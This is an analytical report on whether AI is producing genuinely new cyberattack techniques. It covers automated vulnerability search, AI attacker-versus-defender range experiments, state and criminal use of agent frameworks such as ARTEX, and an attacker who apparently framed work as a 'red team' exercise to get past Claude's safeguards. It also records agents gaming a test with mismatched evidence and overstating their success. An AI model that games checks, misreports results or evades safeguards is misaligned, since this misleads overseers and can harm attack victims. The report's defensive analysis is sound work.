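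The other target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used system for encrypting data with a shared key. *Some Notes About Anthropic's New Results* (2026) describes the attack on it as a modest improvement on one from 2013. The new attack would take 2^89 operations and 2^105 encryptions of text the attacker chose, so nobody could carry it out.

Finding a serious weakness in HAWK resembles finding a vulnerability in one product, while the AES result refines an old attack. An algorithm that Anthropic announced on 30 November may have a wider effect. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that it reduced the company's long-term confidence in two major standards for resisting quantum computers. Steven Murdoch of University College London said there were credible claims that it could affect lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods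 with "no obvious replacement". An attack that worked against the whole family could reasonably be considered a new class, though this algorithm poses no practical threat at present.

### Search with a reliable test

These cases support an argument that invention requires only a way to generate many ideas and a reliable way to test them, not special insight. Fuzzers have long worked this way, but language models start with much better guesses, and computers can test thousands of them overnight. Kettle ran all the tests from one rented server.

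Kettle considers the test more important than the ideas. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of the ideas that don't work. With 30,000 candidates, it could produce almost 300 false discoveries, which could hide the few real ones. He advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose subjects where automatic testing is extremely difficult.

Agents can also exploit weaknesses in a test. When Kettle's agents had to show that they had received another visitor's response, some submitted evidence that matched their own response instead. Code that the agents could not change decided whether each attack had worked, but it accepted this evidence at first. Kettle added more checks to block such tricks, and the system eventually produced no false positives.

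A reliable test can still miss a discovery that its designer didn't plan for. The HTTP Terminator was causing other dangerous behaviour in servers, but at first it reported only desync attacks. Kettle noticed one of the other problems by chance and widened the test, which led to the flaw in Apache Traffic Server. An error in the testing code also spoiled a whole group of candidates for months. After he corrected it, one of those candidates worked on most of a bank's public systems. Kettle thinks a different design might let the system widen its own tests, so the narrow testing could be a limit of his program more than of AI.

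Some results can't be tested by running them. Nobody can perform the 2^89 operations the AES attack requires, so experts have to check the mathematics unless somebody writes a proof that a computer can verify. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nearly two dozen cryptographers formed a group in November to help the world deal with possible breaks. If AI produces such results faster than experts can review them, checking will become a larger share of the work of inventing attacks.

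### Testing against a defended organisation

Critics of the search argument can point out that a company network is a much worse place to test ideas. An attacker sees whether a login works, but not whether it raised an alert. A failed step could mean that the method is wrong, a setting happens to prevent it, or a security team noticed and blocked it. Each attempt may also expose the attacker.

Kettle's experiment answers part of this objection, because he tested on live websites he did not control. But those websites belonged to organisations that had invited testing, and the websites responded immediately. He could also spread his attempts over 30,000 of them, at less than one request per second to each domain. The system can combine its ideas into more than a billion attacks, which would take over 30 years to try on one website at that rate. An attacker targeting a single company would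 have to be far more selective about which attacks to try, or send requests faster and be far more noticeable.

Even on cooperative websites, two servers could give responses that looked the same when only one of them was behaving dangerously. Models repeatedly mistook normal behaviour for a vulnerability, as beginners do. Inside a company, where an attacker also has to guess what the defenders have seen, such mistakes would be more frequent and do the attacker more harm.

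However, this objection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can do much of the inventing outside the victim's network. The inventor of Kerberoasting needed a Windows network, but not a victim's. Anybody can test on their own equipment whether a stolen ticket reveals a password. An attacker can also buy common security products and check whether they react to a new technique. AISI's Zero Energy range shows that agents can already experiment productively on a realistic network that nobody is defending.

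Methods that depend on what people do are harder to test in private. ConsentFix works only if the victim copies an address from one page to another, and an attacker can't find out how many people would do that by testing on a copy of Microsoft's login system. The attacker could try different versions on real employees and count the successes, but each failed attempt would give someone a chance to report the page.

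Private testing therefore makes it cheaper to invent a method that works on a computer. Attackers learn much less from it about whether a particular organisation will notice the method, since that depends on what its staff record, which alerts they read and how they respond.

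## Changing methods after being blocked

An intruder learns about a network's defences mostly by being blocked. When a login fails or a connection closes, the intruder has to decide whether to try again, try something else or leave. Human attackers have long adapted in this way. APTX, the group that Bianco's team fought, changed its web addresses, then its encryption, then its protocol. If an AI agent can make such changes in minutes, blocking one behaviour may gain defenders very little.

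### Three forms of adaptation

Adaptation means changing a method because an earlier attempt failed or drew a response. It takes three forms: retrying with variations, switching to another known technique, and inventing a new one.

An attacker who retries uses the same technique with different details, such as another password guess or a rewritten file. Automated tools did this long before language models. A rule that detects the technique rather than those details should still work.

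Switching means reaching the same goal by a different method that somebody has already documented. *ZERO-APT* (2026) illustrates this with a system that pits an AI attacker against an AI defender. The attacker tries to copy credentials from the memory of the Windows login process, and the defender detects it. In the next round, the attacker succeeds by taking credentials that Windows keeps somewhere else. It then finds that its planned way of running commands on a second machine needs a connection it can't make, so it uses a different remote administration feature. MITRE lists both replacement methods, so a defender could have prepared for them.

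Devising a new technique is much harder in the middle of an attack. Kettle's system needed thousands of attempts and a reliable test. An intruder whom defenders have just noticed doesn't have time for that many attempts and can't make them unobserved.

Even switching methods depends on knowing why the last one failed. In *ZERO-APT*, a separate component called the Judge evaluates each round, and the attacker's planner receives the Judge's observations. A real intruder gets no such report and has to guess why a step failed.

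The risk of each attempt also limits how much an intruder gains from having many techniques. Suppose that each alternative has a 30% chance of working, a 20% chance of getting the intruder thrown out, and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. An intruder with three alternatives has a 52.5% chance of success. Ten alternatives raise that to just under 60%, and adding more can never raise it above 60%. In a private laboratory, where nobody can throw the attacker out, an attacker who tried ten alternatives would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why easy switching helps most where failure has no consequences.

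### AI attackers against AI defenders

AISI's range tests had no security team. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same ranges with and without AI defenders. Attackers achieved 41% to 100% of their objectives on undefended ranges and 0% to 55% on defended ones. On a military range, the attacker took all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. On a company network, the attacker took 45% fewer machines when there were defenders and progressed about a third as fast.

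Two months later, many of the same researchers used these two ranges to study how attackers behave. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the profiles of five state-backed groups. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and patient attackers.) Each profile was a long prompt describing the group's aims, habits and favourite techniques, based on MITRE's page about the group. On each range, every profile came with the same instructions about the target.

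The enterprise range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range had about 15, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of five profiles, two ranges and two defenders. In each run, the defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attacker started, and then both operated at once for about five and a half hours. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled.

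| Profile | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates, but two of the runs are less clear-cut. In both, the attacker used the APT44 profile and took two machines. The researchers count the enterprise run as a compromise, although the defender confined the attacker to two firewalls and the paper's definition requires control of the company's account system or at least three machines. They count the military run as a defence because the attacker broke in after the defender's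 session had ended. Even so, results differed far more between the ranges than between any profiles.

Most of that difference came from how the networks were built. The enterprise range let intruders move around easily, and its firewalls and security tools had preconfigured passwords. On the military range, firewalls and separate network segments held attackers at the edge. Quick detection did little by itself. The fastest detection came after eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still went on to take 12 machines, including the defender's own. In three enterprise runs, the defender never noticed the attacker. Changing passwords before the attack began helped much more. In the two runs where Opus 4.6 had done this for the company's accounts, the attackers got no further than two or three machines.

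Attackers sometimes got round a block. In one run, the defender had restricted access to the domain controller, the server that manages a company's accounts. The attacker with the APT28 profile reached it through another machine it already controlled, then copied the password hashes of all 26 accounts. Tunnelling through one machine to reach another is an old technique, so the attacker had switched to a known method rather than inventing one. It also benefited from a mistake by the defender, whose security script had left a readable password in a temporary folder.

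On the military range, the attackers ran out of alternatives. One run included more than 80,000 password guesses. The attacker with the APT29 profile sent phishing emails that exploited a known flaw, but nothing came back. Another found an exposed remote-access service and used it to map about 40 machines, but couldn't break into any of them. Once switching methods stopped working, the attackers went back to retrying instead of inventing new ones, and well before the end they were scanning the same systems over and over.

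That is evidence against AI attackers easily inventing new methods under pressure, but it covers only one model and a few hours. Opus 4.6 is older than the Astra models that found their own way through Zero Energy. In earlier tests, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole military range, compared with four hours for the enterprise range. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have ended the same way because the agents were already repeating themselves. That may be true of those sessions, but a real attacker could start a new session with a fresh plan.

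### Taking over the defenders' own tool

The attackers' most inventive-looking move in the experiment was taking over Velociraptor, an open-source program that security teams use to monitor and investigate computers. They did this in eight of the ten enterprise runs, or in all ten according to one passage of the paper. They logged in with a preconfigured password and could then run commands with full privileges on the monitored machines, through a channel that looked like ordinary administration. One attacker with the Lazarus profile took control of the whole company this way in 84 minutes without the defender noticing.

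None of the five profiles included instructions to do this, but the agents did it under all of them. Balassone and colleagues call the behaviour undocumented, which is true only in a narrow sense. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017) describes attackers who take over the software a company uses to manage its computers. One group in that entry moved through a network using the victim's own management platform, and another, APT32, spread malware through a victim's McAfee security console. The entry even lists APT44, under its other name, Sandworm, for using a commercial tool that runs programs remotely. *Synthetic APTs* lists one of the Velociraptor takeovers under this technique in its tables.

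Attackers had also used Velociraptor itself before. Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* traces the idea to a security researcher's public remark in 2023 and dates the first confirmed abuse to August 2025. Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes that case, in which an intruder used the program to download another tool, probably to open a connection to a server the intruder controlled. Cisco Talos (2025) investigated a ransomware attack that same month, in which the criminals used Velociraptor to keep access to the victim's machines.

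Those intruders installed their own copies, whereas the AI agents seized one that the defenders were already running. According to guidance from Velociraptor, an unexpected copy of the program leaves recognisable traces, but misuse may look like normal activity at a company that already uses it. Such a company has to collect the program's audit logs and look for unusual commands. So the takeover was at most a new procedure for a technique that MITRE had listed nine years earlier. Still, the agents showed a useful skill by noticing an opportunity in this particular network that nobody had pointed out to them.

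### How alike the attacks were

All 20 runs began with the same three techniques: scanning for machines, finding out what services they offered, and guessing passwords. The profiles differed only later, and mostly in the enterprise runs, where attackers got far enough for differences to appear. The APT28 profile logged in with stolen password hashes. The APT29 profile posed as a domain controller to obtain hashes, and the APT41 profile captured passwords as people typed them. The paper also records each of these techniques under at least one other profile.

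Balassone and colleagues attribute this convergence to shared training data, shared tools and the fact that every attacker started with no knowledge of the network. Their set-up probably added to it. The scaffold gave every agent the same basic instructions, which set out the phases of an attack starting with reconnaissance and ranked methods by how quick and quiet they were. All ten enterprise runs also used the same network, with the same preconfigured passwords at the start of each run. In these conditions, an agent that always takes the easiest route will repeat itself even if it could find other routes.

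AI attackers can also look far more varied than this. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different attack sequences in its 100 runs, a Qwen model 69 and a Gemini model 48. (Claude Sonnet 4 produced 28, but it ran on a different setting and outages at Anthropic cut short 39 of its runs.)

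But the server had only three weak services to attack, and the scaffold instructed models to move on when they got stuck. The sequences therefore differed much more in the order and number of steps than in the ideas behind them. The models also repeated some choices, and GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82% of its runs. A defender who looked for one exact sequence would nearly always miss GPT-4o-mini, but a rule that detects password guessing would work at whatever point in the attack the guessing happened.

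In the enterprise runs of *Synthetic APTs*, the attackers' predictable opening also usually gave them away, because scanning and failed logins are noisy. Balassone and colleagues report that no run showed conventional evasion, such as disguising traffic or destroying evidence. That claim is slightly too strong, because their tables record some tampering with security software. Still, the agents made little effort to hide, even though they had the profiles of some of the world's stealthiest spies.

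In the experiment, a model wrote the report on each run from the logs, and a person then checked it against them, but the resulting tables are not always consistent. For instance, they list the takeover of management software as absent from the APT44 runs, although according to the text all five profiles took over Velociraptor. The main results also come from one attacking model in one scaffold, though a preliminary test in another scaffold reproduced the characteristic behaviour of two profiles. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the scaffold and alias2-mini, and the paper declares no competing interests.

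### What this does to attribution

Investigators often use an attacker's techniques to work out who is behind an attack. Balassone and colleagues think AI will badly weaken this method, partly because agents resemble one another and partly because anyone could tell an agent to imitate a foreign spy agency. They measured the imitation by precision, the share of techniques in the enterprise runs that appear in MITRE's profile of the group being imitated. Precision ranged from 55% for Lazarus to 80% for APT29.

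Any competent intruder would score fairly well on this test, because logging in with valid accounts, guessing passwords and running PowerShell appear in all five profiles. A better test would also score each attacker against the four groups it was not imitating. The agents used only 4% to 34% of the relevant techniques in their profiles, and left out distinctive ones such as custom malware. The researchers say elsewhere that the agents' behaviour bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles. The experiment is better evidence that AI attackers will be hard to tell apart than that they can convincingly imitate a particular group.

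Investigators also have other evidence. Cisco Talos linked its Velociraptor case to a group called Storm-2603 by comparing tools as well as techniques. The criminals' unusual combination of ransomware made Talos more confident in the link, but still only moderately confident.

It may become easier to identify the AI than the person using it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that require an attacking agent to do something that helps identify it before it can continue. One decoy requires a written explanation of a change before it hands over credentials, and a classifier trained on samples can tell models apart by how they write these explanations. Some decoys also ask the agent to name its model when it connects, and many agents do. The combined method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Separate tests, which measured things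 like how long an agent waits for a slow reply, identified the right scaffold out of four 92% of the time.

When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model. Agents can therefore converge on the same techniques but still carry them out in recognisable ways. These habits could help an investigator to connect two attacks, but not to identify the government or gang responsible, because thousands of people can use the same model. They are also useful only if the defender has already studied the model.

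### STAC6994

In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker, which it calls STAC6994, using AI to adapt to specific security products in advance. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how analysts noticed an unfamiliar computer registered in a customer's account, where a folder of test files kept setting off alerts. The computer turned out to be part of a lab for developing malicious software.

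The attacker had set up several virtual machines, including one with Sophos' security software, one with CrowdStrike's and, for comparison, one with neither. About a dozen AI agents had separate jobs, such as preparing machines, running tests and writing documentation. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. The attacker called the project a "red team" exercise, meaning an authorised test of an organisation's defences. Sophos thinks this was probably a way to get around Claude's safeguards.

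The ideas came from published research. The attacker instructed the agents to read articles by the security company SpecterOps, pick out the techniques, match them to MITRE's catalogue, reproduce them in the laboratory and report the results. The attacker had also collected possible methods from the blogs of other security companies. The project produced nearly 80 software modules that tested more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection. Sophos estimates that the agents did in days what would have taken weeks by hand. Its researchers later linked the attacker to ransomware and data theft.

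People still reviewed the results and directed each round. The laboratory's most automated part, a tool for exploring a victim's Windows network, used the results of each task to choose the next one from a fixed list, without using a language model to decide. Ordinary software can therefore switch between known methods during an attack if somebody has written the list.

The agents reported failing often at first and succeeding almost every time after several rounds. Sophos found that the recorded test results did not necessarily support this, and could not explain the discrepancy. The agents may have misread the tests or overstated their success, as Kettle's agents sometimes did. Sophos also has a commercial reason to doubt claims that its product failed, though it published these claims itself.

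An attacker needs only one technique to work. If each of 70 techniques had a 2% chance of getting past a product, and the chances were independent, at least one would work about 76% of the time. Related techniques often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. The attacker also has to know which one worked. Someone who trusted an inflated report might use an ineffective method in a real attack and set off an alert with the first file.

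The case is unusual partly because the attacker tested on a computer that reported to Sophos, so investigators could see the testing. If the computer had not reported to Sophos, the victims' records might have contained no sign of AI. Sophos' *Fake AI real malware attackers impersonating AI brands* reports that the company's response team tagged 86 cases for AI involvement in the year to June 2026 and confirmed 34. STAC6994 appears to be one of four more that analysts identified separately.

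### Cheap switching and common habits

STAC6994's agents worked through more than 70 techniques, while the agents on the ranges in *Synthetic APTs* kept returning to the same few. The main difference was their instructions. The agents on the ranges had a goal and chose their own methods, so they began with whatever usually works. STAC6994's agents were told to reproduce what they found in a reading list, whether or not it was the obvious choice.

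Kettle, too, got more varied ideas by choosing the model's starting material. Convergence therefore looks more like a default than a fixed limit, and an attacker can override it without inventing anything. The attacker still needs some skill to choose the material, build a laboratory and notice when the agents' reports are wrong, but this is far less work than the months it could once take to redesign an operation.

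Attackers who let an agent choose their methods will probably be easier to anticipate than human groups with their own traditions. A defender can run the same model against a copy of the company's network and see which methods it tries first. In *Synthetic APTs*, this test would have exposed the unchanged Velociraptor password before any attacker found it.

More careful attackers can experiment before the attack. If they have already tested ten alternatives against the security software the victim uses, they can move to the next when one fails without stopping to work out why, and each attempt is more likely to work and less likely to get them thrown out. But because the methods come from published research, defenders can read the same articles and test the same techniques, though they have to cover many of them while the attacker needs only one that works.

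## What AI-assisted attackers have done so far

STAC6994's agents reproduced methods that security researchers had already published, and most other attackers who use AI seem to do much the same. AI companies, security firms and government agencies have described AI-assisted attacks on hundreds of organisations. They have found many new tools and a few new procedures, but almost no new techniques.

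### What banned accounts used Claude for

Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 covers the widest range of attackers. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, and all of them fitted MITRE's existing categories.

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the accounts studied, 574 (69%) used it to develop capabilities, MITRE's term for building the means of an attack, and 560 used it to write malware. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to interfere with security software. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Attacks on Kerberos tickets and cloud systems, which are common in real intrusions, were also relatively rare. The study therefore offered many more chances to find new ways of writing malware than new ways of moving through a network.

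The attackers' use of AI became more dangerous during the year. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at detecting serious attackers. The median account used the same number of techniques, 16, in both halves of the year.

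Skill made little difference to how many techniques attackers used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues think five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a well-resourced group. The comparison is loose, because asking Claude about a technique is easier than making it work against a victim. Still, it fits the view that AI makes known techniques easier to learn.

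### Google's trackers

Guru and colleagues saw mostly preparation, but Google's investigators have since found attackers using AI agents in live attacks. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the September edition of Google's quarterly report on attackers' use of AI. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of agents. The agents had written instructions for scanning for vulnerable systems, fixing their own errors and changing internet addresses. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the operation significant for its speed and independence, not its techniques.

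In September Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by the time Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next tracker on 16 November, it had found one that automated two important stages. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes exploit_agent, a set of agents on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely.

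Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* points out that Google distinguishes exploit_agent from a system that carries out every stage of an intrusion by itself, so Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI* goes too far in calling this the first real attack run entirely by AI. Although exploit_agent removed the need for a person between the patch and the attack, its method is old. Human experts have long compared patches to find flaws, and MITRE's catalogue lists both exploiting a public-facing application and installing a web shell.

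Google makes the same judgement about the other frameworks in its November tracker, which include ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI. All three are open-source programs for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. Attackers used CAIRN against targets that included the American aerospace industry, and a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, such frameworks exploit simple vulnerabilities, have a model write malicious code for a single use, and adjust to the results of each attempt. Google concludes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new difficulty is speed and scale. It expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, but these could still consist entirely of known techniques.

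Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Báo Hà Tĩnh gives the monthly average for 2026 as 11. If that covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about nine, so most of the increase came in August. The count includes zero-days found without AI, and it measures new vulnerabilities rather than new techniques.

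### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released on GitHub in July 2026, has spread furthest. The operator chooses the targets and a goal. A planning agent picks the next task and gives it to a worker agent, which runs ordinary testing tools and records what it finds. The planning agent then reads the updated record and picks another task, until it reaches the goal or has nothing left to try.

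The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement warning that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that it lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. The engineer had removed the code on 8 October, but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that other users had made more than 12,000 copies by then. It also quotes the FBI's count of over 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could find on the internet. These figures measure how widely people have installed ARTEX, and some of those people may be legitimate testers.

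Attackers have used AI on a large scale. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda, a spying group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got inside nine of them. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. The agents tried another route when one failed, but the operator still stepped in at important decisions.

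At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws to reach an internal cloud service and then worked its way up to an administrator's account. The chain may well have been new, since few networks have the same weaknesses in the same arrangement, but CrowdStrike found the techniques themselves familiar.

Another group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX to try common passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The group went from choosing its targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In a separate case, an agent searched public code for login secrets, and five minutes later it was taking data from a company's cloud storage for secrets. Microsoft says ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques".

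European governments began to report similar attacks in November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes the first five that Switzerland has confirmed. Four succeeded, including two of the three against critical infrastructure operators, though none caused major disruption. The Swiss agency has not named the victims or the tools. It says AI agents often scan for known weaknesses and switch methods when a defence responds, but this describes such attacks in general, not the five cases. Italy's incident response team watched agents break into many systems within a few hours by chaining known flaws, bad settings and stolen credentials.

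Britain's NCSC has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these attacks mostly relied on leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and weak interfaces between programs. The attackers often didn't need any software vulnerability.

### The nearest candidates for a new technique

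Some of the behaviour investigators have reported looks unfamiliar. The strongest candidates for new tactics or techniques involve AI as part of either the malware or what the attacker exploits.

Some malware queries a language model while it runs. In 2025 Google reported programs that generate scripts and alter their own code to avoid detection. TechNadu's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that interprets the phone's state and generates commands to suit it. Without a model, a person would have to send those commands or the programmer would have to foresee every situation.

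Malware that rewrites itself but does the same things is a new tool variant, even if the rewriting happens on the victim's device. Having a model choose the commands is a new procedure for controlling a device, but the attacker still has to get a program onto the device, and that program still has to read the screen, copy data or do whatever else the attacker wants. The model can also run on the attacker's server. In a campaign against schools and universities that the security company Kaspersky investigated, the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and carried out commands that a model sent from elsewhere, so on the victim's side it worked like any other remotely controlled malware.

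The case that comes closest to a new technique involves a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Its members posed as recruiters to people at cryptocurrency companies, invited them to fake meeting sites and used ClickFix to get them to run malicious scripts. Once inside, they changed Claude Code's settings in the companies' shared code. When a developer next started the assistant, it automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

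This method is a new procedure for an old technique, by the same standard that applies to a PowerShell script. Attackers have long altered startup files and project settings so that a trusted program runs something harmful when it opens. There are still reasons to call the method a new technique, and MITRE could reasonably give it a separate entry. The attackers needed permission to change the shared code and a developer who used Claude Code. Many companies probably did not realize that an assistant's settings could run a program, so they may not have monitored changes to them. There is no sign that AI thought of the method, and a person who knew how Claude Code worked could have thought of it.

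Attackers have also used AI services to move stolen data. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that China-backed hackers stored malicious files with an AI model and sent documents out of compromised systems through the service's programming interface. Intruders already did this with cloud storage and other popular websites, because companies rarely block those sites. Using an AI service is a new procedure that could evade a rule listing the usual storage sites, but not one that looks for unusually large transfers to any outside service.

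"LLMjacking", in which attackers break into a cloud account to use or resell its access to AI models, is a variation on an existing tactic. Criminals have taken over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency for years, and LLMjacking differs only in which computing resource they steal. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in one day. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX campaign that used stolen access to pay for the search for more credentials.

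The unfamiliar behaviour mostly comes from companies adopting AI, which gives attackers new software to abuse, much as new web protocols do. This behaviour is therefore poor evidence that models are inventing methods for attackers.

### What the evidence would miss

Anthropic found that every observation fitted MITRE's catalogue, but its method could have missed new techniques. The researchers selected accounts whose activity was detailed enough to map, summarised each one, extracted techniques from the summaries and matched them to catalogue entries. A summary could have left out an unusual detail, or the researchers could have lost it by choosing the closest entry.

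Broad entries make this more likely. Suppose one of the accounts had developed Shared-Parser Confusion, the new class of web attack that Kettle's system helped to find. Its summary might have said only that the attacker exploited a flaw in a web server, which would have been mapped to exploiting public-facing applications. That match would be correct, but it would hide the fact that the attack belonged to a new class.

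Guru and colleagues consider orchestration a category missing from the catalogue. They noticed it by reading the cases, and the mapping did not reveal it. Whether or not orchestration deserves an entry, a complete match clearly doesn't mean that the catalogue covers everything important.

If the researchers would always recognise a new technique, a rough calculation shows that finding none in 832 accounts would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.4% of such attackers use one. If they would recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to 3.6%, or about 30 accounts in 832. Nobody has published the true recognition rate. Researchers could estimate it by giving analysts an old version of the catalogue and descriptions of techniques that MITRE added later, then counting how often the analysts report that nothing fits.

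Other investigators don't depend on a catalogue to the same degree, but each sees only part of what attackers do.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requests to their own models and the code or commands that result | Attacks that use other models, and often what happened to the victim |
| Incident investigators | Traces in the networks of victims who noticed something wrong | Intrusions that nobody noticed, and often whether AI chose the steps |
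| Researchers who find attackers' servers or run decoys | The attackers' own instructions, tools and records | Attackers who secure their servers and avoid decoys |
| Government agencies | Incidents that victims report, sometimes with secret intelligence | Incidents that victims don't notice or choose not to report |

ARTEX widens the first of these gaps. According to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), Microsoft warns that ARTEX works with almost any language model, including modified ones without safeguards, so no single company can see all its activity. The FBI found that most attackers who run ARTEX use Chinese models, particularly cheap ones from DeepSeek, so Anthropic's study would not have recorded their requests.

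Investigators also learn a great deal from attackers' mistakes. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and it found more than 23,800 stolen secrets on another server left open. Amazon's cloud business set up decoys that imitated AI services, and attackers' agents sent the decoys records of their own campaigns. A group careful enough to keep a new technique secret is less likely to make such mistakes.

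Most of these sources also have something to sell. Google promoted its AI Threat Defense product alongside the November tracker, and Microsoft's advice on ARTEX includes turning on a feature of its Defender software. Security companies have a reason to make attackers sound inventive, so it is somewhat reassuring that both describe the techniques as old. But that description does little to hurt their sales, because the obvious remedy for old methods used at machine speed is automated defence, which both companies sell. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying both that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems and that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defence".

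Government agencies have advice to promote, even though they don't sell products. The NCSC has long told organisations to install patches and protect passwords, and evidence that attackers exploit familiar weaknesses supports that advice. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that AI had not enabled a new class of attack in any of the real attacks the NCSC studied for its 2026 annual review. This is the clearest official statement on the subject, but the review covers only the year to 31 August 2026, when ARTEX had been public for less than two months. Anthropic's study ended earlier, a month before the company announced Mythos Preview.

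Google and Microsoft reached similar conclusions more recently, in November. All these organisations are unlikely to have missed a new technique in widespread use, but they could more easily have missed one that a few attackers used sparingly.

### Why new techniques are scarce

The evidence is strongest that attackers don't need new techniques, because old ones keep working. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that attackers began 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review by exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The authentication keys in it still worked four years later, so the operator could use them to read the organisation's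 email.

Attackers haven't used all the known techniques either. MITRE listed 64 techniques for evading defences when Guru and colleagues did their study, and the banned accounts used only 32 of them.

An attacker who doesn't mind which organisations become victims can also attack more of them instead of developing better techniques. Vapor Panda got into at least nine of roughly 200 organisations, or about 4.5%. If a new technique had doubled that rate, the group would have gained about nine more victims. It could expect about the same gain from attacking another 200 organisations in the same way, which would take 11 days. AI makes attacking more organisations cheaper, so it may reduce the incentive to invent techniques.

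That reasoning fails when the attacker wants one particular organisation. A spy who must get into one well-defended ministry can't make up for failure by attacking 200 others. If new techniques are scarce because attackers don't need them, they should appear first against targets like this, and become more common elsewhere as companies fix their old weaknesses. The present scarcity would then be weak evidence of what attackers will do once their usual methods stop working.

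The evidence suggests that attackers can get new techniques from AI. Kettle's experiment produced a new class of vulnerability, and the Astra models found their own way through Zero Energy. The first result came from an expert with a good test and the second from models running without their usual safeguards, and few criminals have had either. Many attackers struggle with easier tasks. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online, and none worked. Attackers' frameworks also mainly find simple vulnerabilities. But these failures show the limits of ordinary attackers with cheap models.

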